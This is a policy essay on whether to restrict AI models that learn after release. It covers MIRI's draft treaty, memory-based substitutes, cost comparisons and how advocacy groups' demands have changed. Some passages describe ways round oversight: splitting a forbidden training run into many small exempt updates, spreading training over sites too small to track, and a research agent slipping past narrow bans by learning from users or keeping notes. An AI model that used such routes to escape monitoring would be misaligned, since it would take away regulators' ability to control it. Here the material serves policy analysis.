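Suppose a company updates a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens of its users' work, about 1,250 novels' worth of text. The update takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Six H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed could finish it in five hours. The lowest threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, at which a country must start reporting, is 10^22 FLOP, about 238 times as much.

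If the company repeats the update every five hours, the total passes 10^22 with the 239th update, on the fiftieth day. After a year it reaches about 7.4 × 10^22, and after roughly 16 months it passes 10^23, where the treaty bans post-training altogether.

But the treaty has no rule for adding runs together, so on a literal reading the company could update its model every five hours for decades without reporting anything. The treaty's technical staff may change the thresholds, and they would probably also want a rule for repeated runs, because without one a developer could split a forbidden run into a few hundred permitted ones.

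The counting rule would matter within days for a larger product. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 5 billion tokens per cycle needs 3 × 10^21 FLOP for each update. If the updates were added together, they would reach the reporting tier on the first day and the ban after a week, whereas all of them would be exempt if each were counted separately.

Thomson might break the treaty's limit without any repetition. A B200 chip can do roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so 368 of them at full speed for three weeks would do about 1.3 × 10^24. Real training gets only a fraction of that, but even a tenth would exceed the post-training limit of 10^23. The true figure could be lower if the team used fewer chips for the final run. The training also had several stages, and Thomson Reuters could argue that each was a separate run.

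### What could replace live learning

The simplest substitute for learning after release is a schedule of approved releases. The developer collects experience, trains a candidate, tests it, and replaces the old version once a month or once a quarter. The model goes out of date between releases, and how much this hurts users depends on how quickly its accuracy falls. If a frozen model loses d points of accuracy a day and its developer updates it every T days, the average loss is about d × T/2 points.

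As an invented example, suppose a scam filter loses 0.2 points a day. On average, it would be 0.1 points worse with nightly updates, 9 points worse with quarterly ones, and 17 points worse if each update took as long as an ordinary FDA application. A legal model that loses 0.2 points a month would be only 0.3 points worse with quarterly releases, too little for anyone to notice. Scheduled releases could therefore replace continual learning in legal research with little loss, but they would work terribly for scam filtering. They also miss sudden changes, so if a chip factory recalibrated its sensors the day after an approved quarterly update, its model would be wrong for the next three months.

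Slower updates can be an advantage when other people depend on the results. *Work Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adopts a better forecasting method and thereby changes a budget estimate that another team has already used. Somebody then has to work out which calculations to redo and which approvals to reopen. The paper leaves open when the gains from updating outweigh this extra work, and suggests comparing continual updates with updates only between deliveries, or none.

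The other substitutes leave the weights alone and put new information where the model can read it. The best example is also from Bosch. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a chatbot that has answered maintenance questions on one of the company's production lines for eight months. It looks up past faults and repairs in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), which is kept current with workers' feedback. By April 2026 it had answered 10,664 questions. Users flagged 529 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of those, or 3.75 percent of all answers, were wrong. Nobody checked the answers that users didn't flag, so the real error rate could be higher. The chatbot tells mechanics what fixed a machine last time. Bosch's research on changing weights, in the same industry, is for a different job, predicting from sensor data when a machine will next break. A text store can't easily do that, because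 no sentence captures what thousands of vibration readings look like before a bearing fails.

Agents can also write down lessons for themselves, with widely varying results. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) presents a method that collects expertise and lessons from past tasks. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about company databases. Once someone has verified its answers, it stores definitions, such as how a firm calculates a figure. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) describes an agent that moves software from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL, a free alternative, and keeps a memory of its attempts.

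| Test | Without stored lessons | With stored lessons |
|---|---|---|
| *Holding a Steady Course*, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% of tasks passed | 65.7% |
| *Living Context Graphs*, on 146 new questions | 13.7% correct | 36.3% |
| *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* | 0.141 match with the reference solution | 0.155 |

Verification seems to explain much of the difference. Until its last checkpoint, the migration agent's memory held only examples of what not to do, with no confirmed successes. At the end it held 311 items, one of them verified. The database system used a judge to decide which proposed definitions to keep. Switching the judge off made the store about a fifth larger and reduced accuracy on new questions from 36.3 to 19.9 percent.

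The stronger model also gained less in some cases. The method that added 21.7 points to Opus 4.6 added 6.0 to GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2 to GPT-5.4. Updating notes can also cause forgetting, just as updating weights can. After the database system had learned from the new questions too, it answered 8 fewer of the 353 old ones correctly. A rule that forbids weight changes would not prevent this kind of drift.

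Longer context windows are the most literal substitute for learning after release, since the agent rereads everything, but they are expensive. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on 398 tasks of seven kinds in a mixed order. The run cost $39.59 with no memory and $200.14, about five times as much, with one shared history in view. Sorting the tasks so that the agent saw only relevant experience reduced the cost to $61.08, about one and a half times the cost with no memory.

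VentureBeat points out that retrieved text, however well organised, doesn't change what the model absorbed in training. The two can therefore conflict, and the conflict gets worse as the training data ages. A model that learned that a company trades on the stock exchange will still tend to treat it as listed, even when given a document about the delisting.

Karanam, whose company would profit from weight changes, still leaves that example to notes because he thinks a fact such as a delisting belongs in the context, as does one user's dislike of a feature. He would train into the weights only what is true for everyone, such as how to use a tool that keeps failing. If he is right, a ban would do assistants fairly little harm. If a tool fails for everyone in March, the April release can teach the model to use it, after a month of failed calls. The loss would be larger if some skills can't be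 taught through notes, which is the disputed part of Dwarkesh Patel's argument about saxophone lessons.

### Comparing the bills

Substitutes aren't free and neither is training, so the fair comparison is the total cost of each over time. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) offers a formula for it:

TC = F + Σ (M + G + O + N·c + E)

F is the setup cost. The sum runs over each month, where M is human labour (maintenance, labelling and review), G is computing for training, O is fixed running costs, N is the number of tasks, c is the cost of serving one task, and E is the cost of repairing failures. One company might use a frozen model with carefully maintained software around it, and another might use the same software with a model trained for the job. The second company would still have to do all the same software maintenance.

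Suppose, with invented figures, that the frozen route costs $2,000 to set up, $1,000 a month to maintain and $0.80 per task, because the model rereads long notes every time. The trained route costs $20,000 to set up, $5,000 a month for maintenance, labels, training and retesting, and $0.20 per task. Over the first year, training adds $66,000 in fixed costs and saves $0.60 per task, so it pays off above about 9,200 tasks a month. A small firm below that volume would lose nothing under a ban, while a large insurer handling 100,000 claims a month would lose over $650,000 a year.

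The calculation is meaningful only if both routes give the same quality, and it leaves out the cost of maintaining a fine-tuned model. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a tuned model to a private copy of somebody else's program, which is cheap to make but expensive to maintain. When the supplier retires the base model, the customer has to redo the tuning on a new one. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice. If the firm in the example had to repeat its set-up once during the year, the break-even point would rise to about 11,900 tasks a month.

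Stored lessons raised Opus 4.6's success rate by 21.7 points, but they also raised the average cost of a task from $0.19 to $0.80. Over a hundred tasks, that is $61 more for about 22 more successes, or $2.81 each. The extra cost is worth paying if a success saves a programmer an hour, but not if it saves only a minute. Stored lessons would be harder to justify with GPT-5.6 Sol, which gained 6 points, unless they also added much less to the cost.

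None of this gives the cost of a ban for a whole economy. A credible estimate would have to separate what a product earns because it learns from what it would earn anyway. Lyft ran that experiment in public, but companies rarely do. The bigger unknown is how much future products will depend on continual learning. If Patel is right that AI can one day pick up a white-collar job the way a new employee does, most of the cost of a ban would lie in products that don't exist yet, and today's fine-tuning revenue would be almost no help in estimating it. The cost would stay modest if Dario Amodei is right that AI companies can earn trillions of dollars without continual learning. The systems expected to bring the largest benefits also tend to be the ones that frighten advocates of a ban, so a ban's costs and benefits can't be estimated separately.

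### Countries that stay outside

A ban in one country would move some of this work abroad without stopping it. Thomson and Cursor's Composer each started from a Chinese model that anyone can download. If the United States alone forbade companies to change released weights, a firm in London or Singapore could adapt the same models with a few dozen people and a few hundred chips, and sell the result online to American customers. To prevent this, a ban would also have to cover the use of such models, which is much harder to police than their training.

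How much this matters depends on the industry. A legal assistant is easy to provide from abroad over the internet. A fraud filter is harder, because it needs a bank's own transactions, which the bank can't easily send abroad. A factory model has to run beside the machine. But a German car-parts maker that could update its maintenance models would have an advantage over an American one that couldn't, even if no software crossed the border.

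MIRI's treaty tries to solve the problem by having the United States and China lead together. That would remove the two largest suppliers of new base models and most of the reason to fear falling behind at the frontier. The treaty would do less to prevent small adaptations of existing models. *Article II* covers chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Thomson Reuters' cluster was around 800 H100-equivalents and would be hard to hide in a member country. The 70-billion-weight model in the worked example needs only about six for its updates, so a company that ignored the rules could keep training it in secret. A ban with no size threshold would therefore do the most harm to companies that obeyed it, while competitors that ignored it kept fresher models.

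A treaty also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Even if every government signed tomorrow, a company breaking the law could keep teaching a 2026 model new facts and skills for years. Its products would be more up to date than those of a law-abiding rival, though the gap would probably stay small without new base models.

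## How have advocates of restriction adapted their demands?

The main advocates of restriction rarely ask for a ban on all learning after release, which would affect spam filters, fraud checks and factory models. Most of them want to restrict AI that does AI research, AI that tampers with its own controls, very large training runs, or superintelligence itself. Some want a pause that ends once safeguards exist, and others would start by measuring. The dates and the advocates' own explanations mostly suggest that they did not narrow their demands because of the billions of dollars going into continual learning.

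### What they choose to restrict

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has lately concentrated on AI research done by AI. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026), who directs FLI's policy work, backed a request by Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. He asked governments to push companies to limit this practice, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), immediately, until researchers have made it safe. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which 22 organisations had signed by late September, asks for the same limit. The signatories complain that companies set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want governments to create a common threshold that independent bodies verify.

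Neither text defines recursive self-improvement. The signatories refer to "AI that improves itself", which taken literally includes a spam filter that retrains every night, though they were clearly thinking of frontier companies.

Ro Khanna's planned act would also protect a model's core objectives, containment and shutdown controls. According to Stan, Khanna based the bill on talks with AI safety non-profits rather than on requests from AI executives. The non-profits included MIRI, Palisade Research and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). A rule about controls would not cover most products that learn.

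MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors monitor any group of AI chips above a certain computing power, and MIRI raised that limit while writing the treaty. Scher (2025), in the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, put the limit at the equivalent of eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost $200,000 to $300,000. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts it at 16, worth about $500,000, and notes that individuals rarely own that many. In its notes, MIRI calls the higher limit "likely still safe for some time yet" and describes the treaty's numbers in general as guesses that need more study.

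ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence, whatever method leads to it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. ControlAI is more lenient towards "precursors", the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to building superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour explain why in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* Precursors also speed up biology, mathematics and software development, and armies use them in war. Leahy and Alfour argue that a country would therefore weaken itself by banning precursors unilaterally, whereas a unilateral ban on superintelligence would only mean giving up a machine that nobody could control.

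Proposed pauses differ mainly in what would end them. Khanna's would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. FLI's October 2025 statement, quoted in the article *Superintelligence ban* on Kris Yotam's wiki, would prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". Nobody has the job of declaring such a consensus, so FLI's prohibition could last indefinitely. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, would slow development instead of stopping it. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that their plan would spread it over "maybe a decade or so".

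The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in Congress would provide only for measurement, while some campaigners want better measurement as groundwork for a later ban. Brakel asked countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. Peter Barnett of MIRI expects chips to spread, algorithms to improve and companies to release models that can automate AI research, according to the institute's *Summary: TGT's 2026 ICML Papers* (2026). He thinks any of these might make later restrictions unworkable, so he wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they haven't decided to restrict anything.

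### How three groups changed their demands

MIRI has mostly added detail to its demands. In 2024, it said that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster. The 2025 draft treaty sets this out in articles that allow unrestricted training of small models, exempt uses such as medicine, and permit continued use of existing AI. It still caps training compute below the amount used for DeepSeek-R1, so frontier development would stop. The November 2025 version by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China more of the inspection work and adds a list of approved training methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that version, published in May, still predicts that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

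ControlAI has narrowed one demand, at least on paper. *A Narrow Path*, from 2024, included a ban on AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed. ControlAI's later *The Direct Institutional Plan* listed measures that countries could adopt immediately, including a prohibition on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, Leahy and Alfour proposed restricting precursors through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. But they were arguing against a ban on new data centres, and the precursors they discussed were computing power and existing AI systems. ControlAI may still want national bans on automated research, since the British bill it drafted would curtail precursors without waiting for other countries.

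The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed its target most often. In March 2023, its open letter called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and by September 2026 Brakel was asking for limits on recursive self-improvement. FLI's *AI Threat Prevention Act* summarises a proposed law that it published on 4 December. The law would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys AI that could, for example, help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. These demands are compatible, and FLI may want all of them, but its emphasis has moved from how powerful a system is to how companies develop and test it.

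### Anthropic's call for a way to slow down

In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to publish more about how AI tools were speeding up its work and what recursive self-improvement might mean. On 4 June, Anthropic's in-house institute published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark.

Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Favaro and Clark think is unlikely. In the second, which they think the evidence points to, AI does most of the work of building AI while people choose the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI builds its own successors and people mostly check its work. They warn that the rare faults in today's models might then grow more frequent with each generation until people lost control.

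Favaro and Clark want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if such a system existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark wrote that a company that paused alone would mostly just change who was in the lead.

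They acknowledged that this would be difficult. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and a lab that cheated during a pause could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the necessary procedures and trust took decades.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) supported the call but pointed out that it never mentions China, without which a global pause is impossible, and he doubts that China would join. MIRI is more hopeful, and has compiled Chinese statements since 2017 that it reads as willingness to engage on global AI rules. Goldstein also predicted that AI would cut model development time from months to seconds. That goes well beyond Anthropic's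 forecast, in which the supply of computing power still limits how fast development can go.

The call doesn't mention products that learn from their users, and Favaro and Clark don't say whether a paused company could keep updating models it had already released. If updates were allowed, a company might continue much of its development under that name, but a ban on them would stop Cursor's five-hour training cycle as well as work on the next frontier model.

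Many critics thought the call served Anthropic's own interests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing, as Anthropic had reportedly filed its confidential papers only days earlier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he didn't think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. In Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus said Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said more sharply, "you want the government to save us from... you".

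The AI researcher Jeremy Howard tested Anthropic's sincerity with a counter-proposal, which Willison (2026) quoted. The lab with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier AI research, while letting everyone else do so. Howard said that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition. This isn't quite right, because the second-best lab could use the leader's model to overtake it, and the frontier would move. But his main complaint stands, which is that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while asking for a way to slow everybody down. (Howard himself wants recursive self-improvement to be open to all and doesn't want to slow it.)

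In November, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), in which its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that recursive self-improvement was its "competitive advantage". FLI also pointed out that in February Anthropic had abandoned a promise to pause unsafe development, and that it had said in its share-offering papers that Claude was writing over 90 percent of the company's code.

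These critics contradict each other about the danger. Giansiracusa sees useful tools and no "great leap", while Tegmark thinks Anthropic is risking billions of lives. METR estimates, according to FLI, that AI has sped up Anthropic's development by a factor of nearly two. That is a real gain, but far less than the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported, which Anthropic itself said overstates the productivity gain.

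The charge of self-interest is plausible but hard to prove. A warning that Claude might soon build its own successor also advertises Claude, and a verified pause would leave Anthropic near the front. But a company about to sell shares doesn't obviously gain by saying it might stop improving its product. Some of its staff clearly believe in the danger. FLI quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

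The terms of Anthropic's conditional promise to pause matter more than the company's motive. The promise requires nothing of the company until somebody builds a way to verify a pause. If somebody does, outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps its word. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He and the head of OpenAI also proposed on-site inspectors to test their systems. Brakel called that proposal an excellent first step, but warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in the process.

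### Did money for continual learning change the demands?

There is no direct evidence that lobbying shaped what advocates of restriction would exempt. MIRI, ControlAI and FLI give other reasons for their exemptions. That isn't conclusive, since lobbying often leaves no public trace, and Khanna's statement that he didn't follow the wishes of AI executives is only his own account.

The dates also fit badly with the idea that commercial interests shaped the proposals. In 2024, *A Narrow Path* singled out AIs that improve other AIs, before Silver and Sutton published their essay on learning from experience. By the autumn of 2025, MIRI had excluded methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop did not raise money until 2026. Safe Superintelligence raised some earlier, but nobody has connected it to the wording of a treaty. People at companies with a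 stake in continued training have also asked for restraint. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI labs, including senior staff at Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

The economic value of AI in general did influence the demands. Leahy and Alfour give it as their reason for not banning precursors in one country alone, though none of their examples depends on a product that learns from its users. Scher also thinks a good treaty should cost little as well as prevent the danger, but he expects to fall short on cost. In his talk, he compared the AI industry with the market for the ozone-damaging chemicals that the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out. That market was worth around $10 billion, and he guessed that the AI industry was about 30 times bigger.

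Verification also helps explain where MIRI drew its lines. Inspectors can find large data centres by their electricity use, because one H100 chip uses about as much as an average home, and 50,000 use as much as a town. Scher estimates that about three factories make the main component of advanced AI chips, so inspectors could also count new chips as they leave. Groups of chips training a big model together must constantly exchange weight updates, but they need to exchange very little data to answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups, which would leave a chatbot working but make large-scale training very inefficient.

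This would explain a rule that restricts weight changes but ignores notes, though Scher doesn't make that connection. An inspector monitoring the chips couldn't tell an assistant reading its own notes from one reading anything else. The method would still miss small updates, because the limit would barely affect a company that could train its add-on weights within one group of chips.

Size thresholds are easier to evade than they look. In another of MIRI's 2026 papers, Robi Rahman simulated training spread over many sites, each too small for regulators to track. He found that a developer with under $4 billion of hardware could exceed 10^26 FLOP, the highest threshold in any current regulation. This approach is expensive and inefficient, but a government that badly wanted a frontier model could afford it.

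Political feasibility has probably influenced the bills in Congress more than it has influenced the non-profits' own proposals. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of both houses had asked for concrete proposals. MIRI said it had much more to offer on laws that would address the core problem than on laws that are easier to pass but less useful. It didn't expect governments to adopt its treaty soon. These statements suggest that MIRI wasn't softening its demands to win votes. Its staff also work on smaller steps for governments that want to keep the option of a shutdown open, but MIRI doesn't recommend that course.

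The alarm of mid-2026 best explains the change in FLI's demands. FLI responded to Anthropic's call four days after publication, and by September it was asking for limits on recursive self-improvement specifically. The AI Safety Connect statement, which FLI signed, gives as a reason that the frontier companies themselves recognise the danger of crossing that threshold. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the American and British bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. But the alarm can't explain the older demands. The scientists who met in Beijing had put self-improvement among their red lines more than two years before Anthropic's post, and MIRI was already asking for a worldwide shutdown.

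### Restricting the research itself

Investors in continual learning do not appear to have softened MIRI's position. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty restricts research into better ways of training AI, which is the purpose of companies such as Ineffable Intelligence.

Scher supports the restriction because AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms. If a treaty limited only computing power, algorithms would keep improving and so would AI. To show how fast this can happen, Leahy and Alfour give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train. Training an equivalent now costs about $73. Cheaper chips account for part of the fall, but a fixed limit on FLOP would still permit steadily better models.

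Enforcing a research ban would mean monitoring people. Scher estimates that the top AI companies employ 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that a wider count, including hardware companies, might reach 100,000. Inspectors could interview them and work inside companies, as federal inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The draft treaty would let the new agency monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who used to work on restricted topics. This would be a heavy burden on a researcher who now improves, say, a factory's maintenance models, and the agency might have to follow her because her new work resembles her old work.

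American law may not allow all of this, because the First Amendment protects most scientific publication. The closest precedent Scher cites is the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The government used the law against a magazine, *The Progressive*, in 1979, but the case ended before it reached the Supreme Court. Scher concedes that nobody really knows whether the law is constitutional.

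MIRI also hasn't settled what the ban would cover. When a reader suggested ways to define the forbidden research, one of the agreement's authors replied that the team didn't have good answers about the details of *Article VIII*. Scher's later *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes more than 20 ways to check compliance, from international search warrants to automated reviews of training code, but deliberately takes no position on where the boundary should lie. The research ban is still one of the plan's weak points, as Scher described it in his 2025 talk.

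The list of approved methods in the November 2025 version avoids part of the problem, because inspectors would only need to check whether a technique was on the list instead of judging whether it was dangerous. A company could keep updating a permitted model with methods it already had. But if somebody invented a better defence against forgetting, the company would have to wait until the list included it, and the inventor might already have broken the rules. Safety research that replays old examples to protect a model's refusals could face the same restriction, since it also improves a training method.

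### An agent that learns to do AI research

Narrow demands avoid most of these costs but leave a gap. Suppose a law bans AI from doing AI research but exempts ordinary learning, so that coding assistants can pick up their users' habits. An AI lab could then give its engineers a coding assistant that remembers their corrections when it picks a bad experiment, just as the programmer's assistant remembered to use her team's logging tool. After a year of learning only from its users, as the exemption allows, the assistant may be good enough at choosing experiments to run the research by itself.

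Anthropic says its models still lack this kind of judgment. They are already good at carrying out research that people have set up. In one test, AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

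To measure judgment, Anthropic took 129 sessions in which a researcher had chosen a wrong approach and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. In 127 other sessions, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic used the sessions as a test, but a record of a mistake and what eventually worked is also good training material, and any lab whose researchers use AI agents collects such records every day.

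How far a rule would catch this agent depends on what the rule targets:

| What the rule restricts | While the agent learns from engineers | Once it starts designing models |
|---|---|---|
| AI research done by AI | Allowed, if the law treats this as ordinary learning | Banned, if inspectors find out |
| Changes to goals, containment or shutdown controls | Allowed | Allowed, if it leaves these alone |
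| Training runs above a certain size | Allowed, if each update is small and counts separately | Allowed until it starts a large run |
| Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed until the result qualifies |
| Research into better training methods | Allowed, if it learns by approved methods | Restricted, whether people or AI do the work |

Only the first and last rules would stop the agent when it begins research, and both depend on somebody noticing that it has. Scher thinks that would be hard. While people do the research, inspectors can track a few thousand researchers. Once AI does it, inspectors would have to find out whether anyone, anywhere, was running a capable model and asking it about AI development, and the chip activity would look the same as in any other conversation. The agent in the example would make this even harder, because the lab would have a lawful reason to own it, train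 it and run it all day.

Removing the exemption for learning wouldn't fully close the gap either. The lab could freeze the assistant's weights and let it keep notes on which experiments had worked, and most of these rules would not treat the notes as training. Such notes already help some agents a great deal. A law that also covered notes would apply to the research agent, along with every assistant that remembers its user's preferences.
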